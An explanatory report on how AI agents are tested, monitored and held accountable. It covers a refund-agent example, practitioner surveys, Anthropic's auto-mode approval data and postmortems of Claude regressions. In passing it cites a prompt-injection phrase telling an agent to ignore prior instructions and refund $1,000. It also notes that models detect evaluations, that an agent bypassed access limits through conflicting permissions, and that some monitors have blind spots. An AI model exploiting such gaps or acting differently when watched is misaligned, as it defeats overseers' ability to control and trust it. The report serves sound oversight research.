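# Explainability and accountability of AI agents in live use

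## What it means to test, explain and answer for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, with some freedom to choose how. A chatbot can tell a customer a shop's refund policy, while an agent can also open the customer's account, check the order against the policy and send the money. Developers test agents before release, but an agent may act differently on the same request from one day to the next, and many of its mistakes appear only once it handles real accounts. Someone then has to find out what the agent did, work out why, and correct the mistake.

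### A refund agent and the parties around it

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for product teams, describes an agent as a model, a set of tools and written instructions. The model reads the request, calls a tool, reads the result and keeps calling tools until it produces a final answer or hits a limit. The guide gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because refunds involve exceptions and context that fixed rules handle badly.

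An online shop might use an agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a day. For each one, the agent looks up the account, confirms the customer's identity, fetches the policy and decides whether the order qualifies. It can pay out up to $100 on its own.

Several parties are involved with this agent. The model provider trained the language model and sells access to it. The agent builder wrote the instructions, connected the tools and sells the result as a product. Both count as providers, and one company may do both jobs. The shop is the deployer, which uses the agent under its own authority and connects it to the payment system. The user is the customer who types the request. There may also be an affected outsider who never dealt with the agent, such as a small seller on the shop's marketplace whose balance the shop debits for every refund.

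The shop has the payment records but can't see inside the model, the model provider can see inside the model but doesn't have the payment records, and the seller sees only a debit. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts possible auditors by this kind of access. A company's own staff can usually inspect the model and its training. Regulators and trusted third parties typically get partial access, while outside researchers and users can only send inputs and see the outputs.

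### What happened, why, and who must answer

Suppose the agent sends $90 to someone who does not own the account. "What went wrong?" is then at least three questions, though people tend to ask it as one.

The trace is the stored record of what happened in a run, including inputs, model outputs, tool calls, results and times. It differs from the agent's self-report, which is what the agent says about its actions or reasons, and from the outcome. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent that ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the booking exists in the airline's database. In the shop, "your refund is on its way" is a self-report, the call to the payment tool is in the trace, and the bank ledger shows whether money moved.

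A causal explanation of a failed run identifies what would have had to be different for the run to end well. Engineers call the search for the responsible component and step failure attribution. A trace lists events in order but does not establish what caused them. It may show that the identity check returned "no match" and that the payment followed anyway. The instructions may have been ambiguous, the model may have misread the reply, or the tool may have returned its answer in an unfamiliar format. To tell these apart, somebody has to rerun the case many times with one thing changed, because results vary between runs. Sometimes no single part looks broken. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a model presents it as current and a technician accepts it. They also warn that a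 model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect the process that produced its conclusion, so the agent's own account of why it acted is weak evidence.

People and organisations must answer for an AI agent, which means explaining the outcome, correcting it and bearing the consequences. An agent can do none of this in the relevant sense, because it has no money for repayments and no licence to lose. Pan and his co-authors reject treating the agent as "the accountable control itself". They propose that a company specify the agent's work as carefully as it would a junior operator's, and restrict its authority as it would an untrusted service account's.

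Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. The shop may have a perfect trace of the $90 payment and still not know why the agent ignored the failed check. Its engineers may find the cause, such as an old copy of the policy, but still not know who should pay, because the shop wrote the policy, the builder's software stored the old copy, and the contract doesn't specify which of them is liable. The shop may also accept responsibility and repay the rightful customer on the day of the complaint, even though it deleted the logs a week earlier and nobody can find out what the agent did.

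### Testing before release

Pre-release QA (quality assurance) covers all testing and review before an agent, or a change to it, goes live. It usually begins with a test set, a fixed collection of cases with known right answers. Anthropic's guide gives an example of such a case, in which a refund agent handles a frustrated customer. Code checks that the agent called the identity tool, kept the refund to $100 or less and sent a confirmation, and that the refund is recorded as processed and the ticket as closed. A second model grades whether the agent explained itself clearly and based its answer on the policy it fetched. The conversation is limited to ten turns.

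The same guide advises teams to grade an agent's results more than the path it took, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. Refund tests still need to check the path, because a payment without an identity check is a failure even when the customer is genuine. They also need requests that the agent should refuse, or the team will end up with an agent that approves every refund. Tests can also be wrong. An Anthropic model scored 42% on one benchmark before a researcher found grading errors and unclear tasks. It scored 95% after the team fixed them and made the software around the model less restrictive.

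The next step is to test with simulated users, where another language model plays a customer who changes their mind, leaves out the order number or gets angry. In adversarial testing, people or models try to make the agent misbehave. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000. In shadow running, the agent drafts a decision on each real request, human staff make the actual decision, and the team compares the two. Finally, the shop may try a limited rollout, in which the agent serves a small share of customers or handles only small sums. This becomes a staged release if the shop expands the rollout in steps, each depending on the results so far.

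A deployer can also use a pilot to learn which decisions still need a human. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a statistical method for this. Experts grade answers from the pilot, and the method compares candidate rules for when the agent may release an answer on its own. The organisation sets a maximum error rate for released answers and a maximum chance of approving a rule that exceeds that rate. Among the rules that pass, the method picks the one estimated to automate the most work. Each rule has to be judged on graded answers that it would release, because a rule that releases only easy refunds can be safe even if the agent's overall accuracy is mediocre.

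### Watching the agent in live use

Live monitoring means measuring and reviewing what an agent does once it acts on real systems or serves real users. The usual tools are sampling, alerts, complaints and audits, none of which catches everything.

Sampling means reading a share of the traces. If the shop's staff read 100 of each day's 10,000 traces and one run in a thousand goes wrong, there are ten bad runs a day and the staff can expect to find one every ten days. Automatic alerts cover every run, but only detect patterns that somebody thought to define, such as an unusual total paid out in an hour. Complaints reveal problems nobody foresaw, but Anthropic's guide describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe issues. Complaints about refunds are also skewed towards unfair refusals, because a customer paid by mistake has little reason to write in. In an audit,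 reviewers check the system against a stated standard, less often but more thoroughly, and they can check only what they have access to.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected such difficulties from three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. Logs are scattered across different systems. The correct answer for a live case often arrives late or never, so the shop might learn of a fraud weeks after the payment. One workshop participant found it unclear what the plan was once monitoring had detected an anomaly.

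### Choosing a response

That plan is a matter of escalation: passing a case to someone with more authority, who may take over or choose a stronger measure.

| Choice | What it does | In the refund case | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over | Moves one case to a person | A clerk decides the disputed refund | The agent goes on with all other cases |
| Restrict | Removes some of the agent's powers | The payment limit falls from $100 to $20 | Smaller errors continue |
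| Pause | Stops the agent | Staff take the whole queue | Customers wait; past errors stand |
| Roll back | Returns the system or its data to an earlier working state | The shop restores last week's instructions | Money already paid does not come back |
| Notify | Tells affected people, the provider or an authority | The account's owner learns of the payment | The fault remains |

A serious failure may require several of these responses at once, from different parties. The agent can hand over a case on its own if the builder gave it a way to do so. The shop can pause the agent. The model provider may be the only one who can restore an earlier version of the model, and the law may require some of the notices.

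OpenAI's guide recommends bringing in a person when the agent has failed more often than a set limit allows, or when it is about to do something sensitive, irreversible or costly, such as authorising a large refund. To prepare for the second case, the builder rates each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change data, whether anyone can undo the change, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Looking up an order would rate low and sending a payment high. Handing over in time should not count against the agent. Pan and his co-authors class it as reliable behaviour when an agent recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case on.

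### What a passed test proves

Surgeons faced the statistical problem long before AI developers did. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported no complications that the risk was not necessarily zero. They recommended a simple formula, which they credit to Hanley. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

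The rule comes from the chance that n independent runs all succeed, which is (1 − p)^n if the true failure rate is p. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n. The same method works for other confidence levels. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing AI policies trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that about 45 runs without failure are enough to certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence.

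If the refund agent passes 300 test runs without an error, the upper bound on its error rate is 3/300, or 1%. At 10,000 requests a day, that means up to 100 wrong decisions daily, though the true rate may be far lower. The test is weak at catching moderately bad agents. An agent that fails in 0.2% of runs, and so makes 20 mistakes a day, has about a 55% chance of passing all 300 runs. To lower the bound to one mistake a day, the shop would need 30,000 runs without an error, which is three full days of its traffic with every decision checked.

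This assumes that the test detects every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says that readers of a report of zero adverse events should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the refund test's graders catch only half of the wrong payments, 300 clean runs support an upper bound of 2% on the rate of wrong payments, not 1%.

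An agent that is nearly perfect at every step can still fail often on long tasks. If a refund takes ten independent steps and each goes right 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. That means over 950 failed requests a day. To reach 99% for the whole task, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. This calculation assumes that one bad step spoils the task, so an agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better.

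### Why live use breaks the assumptions

Both calculations assume that the runs are independent. A team that builds 30 cases and runs each ten times has 300 results, but if the agent treats each case the same way every time, it has only 30 pieces of evidence and a bound of nearly 10%. Anthropic's guide notes that test runs can also fail together because they share a limit, such as too little memory on the test machine. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes two causes within the agent. Each step depends on what came before, and different layers of the system often share one underlying model, so they tend to fail together.

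Dependence between failures can make a multi-step task more reliable, but it can also make safeguards less effective. If ten steps each fail 1% of the time, at most 10% of tasks can contain a failure, however the failures are linked, and only 1% will if all the failures occur in the same runs. Suppose an agent misses 1% of frauds and a second model, checking its work, also misses 1%. If the misses are independent, one fraud in 10,000 gets through. If both models miss the same frauds, for example because they accept the same forged documents, one in 100 gets through and the second check adds nothing.

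The calculations also assume that live cases resemble the test cases. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, call a version of this the transport assumption, which is that success rates measured from prepared starting points are upper limits on the rates in deployment, whatever has happened before. The test doesn't check this assumption. They study agents attempting dangerous multi-step tasks, where success is the harmful outcome, and show that the risk depends heavily on how much progress a failed attempt erases. In one example, a task has four stages, and ten tests of each stage produce no successes. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results show with 97.5% confidence that the risk of completion stays under 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, that limit holds for only ten attempts. The same reasoning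 applies to a fraudster at the refund desk, who is far more dangerous if a passed identity check stays valid for the next try.

Ordinary customers' requests differ from test cases too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, count it as a robustness failure when an agent handles "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan", or makes mistakes when a database returns its columns in a different order. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. An agent may also behave differently in use than in testing, because some models have detected that they were being evaluated, as Rao and her co-authors note.

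Last, the bound applies only to the system that was tested. Pan and his co-authors want a company to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and to retest whatever the change affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold. Little research addresses this problem. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems by their main concern; 105 dealt with behaviour and 14 with whether validity lasts over time. The shop may not know that its system has changed, because a model provider can update the model behind the refund agent while the shop's own instructions, tools and policy stay the same.

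## How teams test and supervise agents in production

Companies keep their agents' designs confidential, so little is public about how they handle agents that change or fail after release. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) gathered first-hand accounts between April and November 2025. They interviewed the engineers behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and six in final pilots, and ran an online survey that drew 306 valid responses. Their main analysis uses the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so many of the figures rest on only 30 to 60 answers.

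### Short runs and narrow permissions

Most agents in the study have limited autonomy. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the team had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, with some freedom within each stage. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent migrates old code to a new version inside a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and its changes reach the real system only after automatic checks.

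The interviewed engineers said they limited how many steps an agent could take because their problems were complex, agents plan unpredictably and long runs take time. They knowingly gave up capability for control. A step limit also caps how many small errors can accumulate before a person checks the work.

Teams also restrict what an agent can access and change. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change it. One such agent investigates outages for site reliability engineers, the staff who keep online services running. It writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which the engineers carry out. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around those limits when a tool and a document had conflicting permissions.

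The main users are employees of the deploying company for 52% of the surveyed agents and outside customers for 40%. Several teams deliberately started with employees, because mistakes do less harm inside the company and a colleague can step in. There is usually time for a colleague to do so, since two thirds of the respondents who answered a question on speed could accept response times of minutes or longer.

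When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to the analysis, the typical number of unsupervised steps rose. They conclude that teams reduce an agent's freedom before release. However, the survey compares different systems at one point in time, so the difference may also arise because cautious designs are more likely to be released.

### How teams check the work

Only 31 respondents said how they evaluate their agents. Of these, 74% have people check the outputs, 52% use a second AI model as a judge and 42% use fixed rules. Pan and colleagues describe the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, and 39% combined human checks with a model judge, so the figure only shows how common human checking is. The interviews are better evidence that human evaluation comes first, because every interviewed team that used a model judge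 also had people review its work. In two cases the judge scores its confidence in each answer and an expert sees all the low-confidence answers. The team also reviews a random share of the high-confidence ones, which lets it find errors the judge was confident about.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed test set). They relied on user feedback, live monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. Of the other five, one wrote its benchmark from scratch with expert answers, and four assembled theirs from old test cases, logs and support tickets.

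The teams without benchmarks had practical reasons for not having them. Regulated fields have little public data to build on, and the insurance and site reliability teams reported spending months collecting and labelling data. A company that automates communication for other businesses found that each client had its own tools and local way of speaking, so a test set made for one client was of little use for the next. It can also take a long time to learn whether an agent was right. A coding team quickly sees whether the agent's work compiles and passes its tests, but an insurance team may learn of a bad decision only through a financial loss or a patient's delayed approval.

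Upgrading the underlying model can also break a working agent. One team, whose agent helps with all stages of software development, found that its prompts, the surrounding software and even its evaluations had come to depend on how the old model behaved, so it had to keep that model running next to the new one. Similar worries discourage teams from training a model on their own data. Fourteen of the 20 teams use models as the provider supplies them, and interviewees said they would have to repeat any custom training, at some cost, whenever the version changed.

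Most of the interviewed teams had no fixed set of test cases to rerun after an upgrade. An A/B test may show that an upgrade has made the agent worse, but only after some real users have used the worse version.

### How far the survey's figures carry

Pan and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts and referrals, and advertised the survey at Berkeley events and in online groups. Most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas, with a few in Europe. People could talk only if their company's policy allowed it. The main results leave out agents that never reached a pilot, so they can't show whether the teams behind those agents used the same methods. The researchers did not inspect any of the systems, and they describe direct auditing as follow-up work.

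The small samples also add uncertainty. Even if the 31 respondents who answered about evaluation had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around the 74% would run from about 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat their findings as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

When 29 of the survey's respondents ranked their challenges, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, as the top one. Only one respondent (3%) chose transparency and governance, the category that covers explaining decisions and settling who is liable for them. Pan and colleagues warn that a low rank means a challenge is less pressing, not that it has been solved. Perhaps questions of explanation and liability seldom come up while most agents serve coworkers who check the output anyway.

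### What deployers struggle to monitor

Rao and colleagues asked practitioners directly about live monitoring. In April and May 2025 they held one workshop with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and a larger one with 157 participants. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop notes, along with excerpts from published papers, into six kinds of monitoring:

- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended. A refund agent's decisions may get worse after the shop changes its policy.
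- Operations: whether the service stays available and consistent across its infrastructure.
- Human factors: whether people understand the system and get good results from it.
- Security: where attackers or dishonest users could exploit it.
- Compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and internal rules.
- Large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects on people are good.

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published papers, which gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers have neglected human factors.

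When several agents run on different machines, delays between them add to the problem of scattered logs, because nobody can record the state of all the agents at the same moment. Many of the reported barriers are organisational. Companies share few incidents with each other. There is no central body to report to, and each public incident database uses its own criteria. Participants said that what counts as an incident depends heavily on news coverage, and some did not know where to report a model's misbehaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Privacy law and contracts with business customers can also prevent a company from sharing its logs.

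Companies also have weak incentives to monitor agents and report incidents. Monitoring long agent tasks is expensive, especially if a person has to take part. One participant pointed out that customers have to want monitoring enough to pay for it as an extra feature. Others saw little reason for a company to report its own incidents, and disclosure can expose the company to legal claims.

The workshops did not settle who should do the monitoring. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" At the online shop, staff watch the payments, the builder watches its software and the model provider watches for misuse of the model, so each may assume another would notice a run of wrong refunds. Rao and colleagues collected views and did not measure how often these problems occur. Research on remedies is also limited. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*,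 Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of remedies and found that few had tested them in realistic production settings.

### How people supervise an agent

Many teams fill these gaps with a human in the loop, a person who approves the agent's actions or checks its results. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Before a task, these developers write standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions. They plan the task with the agent, often cutting it into small pieces. They can also watch the agent as it works, and they review the result.

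Most of the developers never looked at the agent's reasoning during a run, and those who did only skimmed it. Stepping in midway did not work well. One developer found that an agent did not recover after a correction, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. Most of the effort went into reviewing finished work. This is hard because the developer has to understand a large amount of code that they did not write, and has to reread all of it after each fix, since the agent may have changed other parts.

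To keep up, the developers took four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, relying on a self-report instead of the trace. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month before, and said the lines he reviewed "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents with the same blind spot would also agree.

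One developer, however, read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how the code worked. The sample is also narrow, since 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same technology company as the researchers. The participants gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why watching them seemed unnecessary.

### How often people catch a dangerous action

Interviews can't measure how many bad actions get past a reviewer, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some numbers on its coding agent. Claude Code traditionally asked users to approve each command before running it, and they approved 97% of these prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence that users miss bad commands, because most commands are harmless.

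Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it announced in the same post that automated review would replace these prompts as the default. Low stakes are less likely to explain the fall within a session, because the testers had as little at stake at the beginning as at the end.

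Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes two ways users avoided permission prompts. They could set up a sandbox, which is safe but takes work to configure, or switch off all permission checks, which is unsafe in most situations. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing certain shell commands to run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

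Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising wears down the supervisor. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that when an automated system works well, its operator has little to do, so the operator's skill and grasp of the situation decline. The operator is then badly prepared to take over when a rare failure occurs. With an agent, the supervisor is usually also the user, who wants the task finished and has to judge a long stream of plans and tool calls produced faster than anyone can read.

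User approvals may also create a feedback loop that steadily weakens supervision. Suppose a tired user approves a smooth, confidently worded plan without reading it. If the developer counts that approval as a success and uses it in training, the next version of the agent may get better at producing plans that tired people approve.

Anthropic's experiment is consistent with the part of this argument about attention. The evidence for lost skill is more indirect, and some of it comes from other uses of AI, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. The feedback loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call it potential. They respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise in the middle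 of a plan. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust.

### Designing better oversight

Human oversight may still work even though people approve too easily when asked all the time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that a supervisor need not approve every action but must be able to intervene when it matters. Anthropic's permission data offer some support for this. Users reject only 3% of requests to run a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. Plans come up less often and give the user more to judge. Many of those rejections may be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans.

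Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to make better use of a supervisor's attention. An agent can complete a logical unit of work before submitting it for review. The software can require the supervisor to record a judgement before it shows the agent's recommendation. A deployer can rotate staff, enforce breaks and have staff do some of the work without AI to stay in practice. The deployer can also keep the reviewer separate from anyone who benefits when the output is approved.

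Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer finds them. A missed error could trigger a break or retraining. An organisation could then measure its oversight instead of assuming it works, much as Anthropic did with one planted command per tester. They concede that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which a manager could misuse in performance reviews, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Their work is a position paper, and they have not tested the full set of proposals on agents in use.

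In Anthropic's auto mode, users no longer have to approve most actions. A separate automated check, called a classifier, reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

The classifier blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Human testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through. If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, the share of dangerous commands blocked would have risen by about half a percentage point, and 110 would still have passed.

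Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, agrees that constant approval prompts do not lead to safe behaviour, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode missed. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file it reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, so the upper bound on the success rate could be as high as about 4%, rather than the 0.4% that 720 independent attempts would give.

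Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Its customer story *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions in parallel without approving each step, but switches back to manual review when the agent's work touches other teams.

### More autonomy since the Berkeley survey

The Berkeley survey closed in October 2025. Later measurements by Anthropic point to greater autonomy, although they count minutes and approvals, not steps. A Claude Code turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so the growth was among the most ambitious users.

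Users also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That may be right, but people interrupt for reasons other than safety too. The most common reason was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

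The company also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents its customers had built. About 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Claude classified the calls without access to reviews that took place later in customers' own systems.

In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. A year after the survey, Claude Code users on these plans no longer approve each action unless they choose to. These figures don't cover the insurance or personnel agents from the Berkeley interviews. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and other industries may be moving more slowly.

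### Turning alerts into decisions

When people approve fewer actions in advance, they depend more on alerts, and someone has to decide which alerts a person should see. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) approach this with failure mode and effects analysis, which ranks the ways a system can fail by how much harm they do. They borrow the method from aerospace, car and medical-device engineering, and their version has four levels of severity, each with its own response. The refund examples below are illustrations.

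| Level | Effect of the failure | Response | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | Compromises the whole process | Halt automated processing and escalate at once | The agent pays anyone who asks |
| L2, critical | Produces a materially wrong result or misses a significant finding | A person reviews it before anyone relies on the result | $90 goes to the wrong account |
| L3, marginal | Gives a degraded but usable result | Staff check samples from time to time | The refund is right but the explanation is confusing |
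| L4, negligible | Has minimal effect | Software handles it, or staff defer it | A log entry lacks a label |

The full method also considers how likely a failure is to recur and how much of the system it affects. In their experiment, Boston and colleagues used severity alone, which they had largely set in advance for each type of monitor.

They tested the method on synthetic audit documents from 120 fictional companies, with ten files per company. For 100 of the companies, they made a second version with one planted error, such as a wrong total or a date out of sequence, which gave 220 runs. They deliberately chose an unfinished agent system with two known faults. The system read every document as an invoice, and the step meant to compare documents with one another received nothing to compare.

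The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The triage rules sent the 243 L2 findings to people and the other 10,210, all L3, to automatic tracking. This cut the number of findings people had to read by a factor of 43.

The 243 alerts may not have been the right ones to read. Of these, 220 came from a single false alarm, because the test simulator had counted hidden Mac files as missing documents, which left 23 others. The monitors also failed to distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones, because the system's own faults obscured the difference. The experiment shows that severity rules can reduce the number of alerts, but not that the remaining alerts include the failures that matter. Boston and colleagues used synthetic data and report none from production.

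The rules also misrouted the most important fault. Reading every document as an invoice caused 10,057 of the findings, but each was marginal on its own, so all of them went to automatic tracking, which no person reviews. Boston and colleagues recognised the fault because every run produced about 46 such findings, with almost no variation. Someone at the deployer has to review totals like these as well as individual alerts.

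Some of the monitors can't detect a fault that lowers every score in a run equally, because they compare each document only with the others in that run. They calculate z = (x − m)/s, where x is the document's score, m is the average for the run and s is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread. The usual threshold for an alert is a score two standard deviations worse than average. A fault that lowers every score equally also lowers the average by the same amount, so z doesn't change and the fault triggers no alert.

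Small batches make this worse, because an extreme score also increases the standard deviation. Among n documents, a score's z-value (its distance from the mean in standard deviations) can never exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is about 2.85 for ten documents. Boston and colleagues set one timing monitor at a threshold of 3, and it produced no findings in 220 runs. They also compared whole runs with one another, leaving out the run being examined so that it could not distort the average. But this comparison also misses a fault that every run shares. To detect it, a team needs measurements from a version that worked or an independent standard for a correct result.

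## A coding agent that got worse after passing its tests

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic released changes that made its products worse, even though it had working versions to compare them with. In August 2025, three faults on its servers lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers, including those in the coding agent Claude Code. In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code itself had a similar effect. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, September 2025) explains the server faults, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 23 April 2026) explains the changes to Claude Code. Engineers call this kind of decline a regression. It is harder to spot than an agent deleting a database, because the agent keeps working and some of its work is still good.

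### Three server faults in 2025

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began misrouting some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

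The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to its probability. The error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September, though it had probably done so earlier for Opus 4.1. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice in which the company said it had reversed a server software update after 56.5 hours of poor answers from that model. The dates match those of the TPU fault, which went on affecting Sonnet 4 for another five days.

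The third fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token, so they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code that selects tokens, believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a different bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic rolled the code back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

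Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, and tries them on a small "canary" group of users first. It did not publish the results for each of the three changes, but says its evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The 2026 faults were in the software around the model, and customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

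On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting from high to medium. Some users had complained that the agent thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter delays on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the decline worth accepting. Users soon said the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company reversed its decision.

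The second change, on 26 March, was meant to reduce the processing needed to resume an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made its previous edits. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted it again on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. The agent kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. They also hit their usage limits sooner, probably because each deletion forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have reused from storage.

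This bug got past human and automated code reviews, tests of individual functions and of the whole product, automated verification, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

The third change accompanied the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The new model was wordy, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions the software gives the model) limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic had found no regression in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they removed the instruction on 20 April.

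| Change | Went live | Complaints | Finding the cause | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From early August, with a spike on 29 August | Investigation opened in late August | From 4 September, after 30 days |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | 25 August | Mixed with the others | By 2 September | 2 September, after 8 days |
| New token-selection code | 25 or 26 August | Reports on Opus 3 noticed after the first rollback | By 4 September for Haiku 3.5 | 4 to 12 September, after 9 to 18 days |
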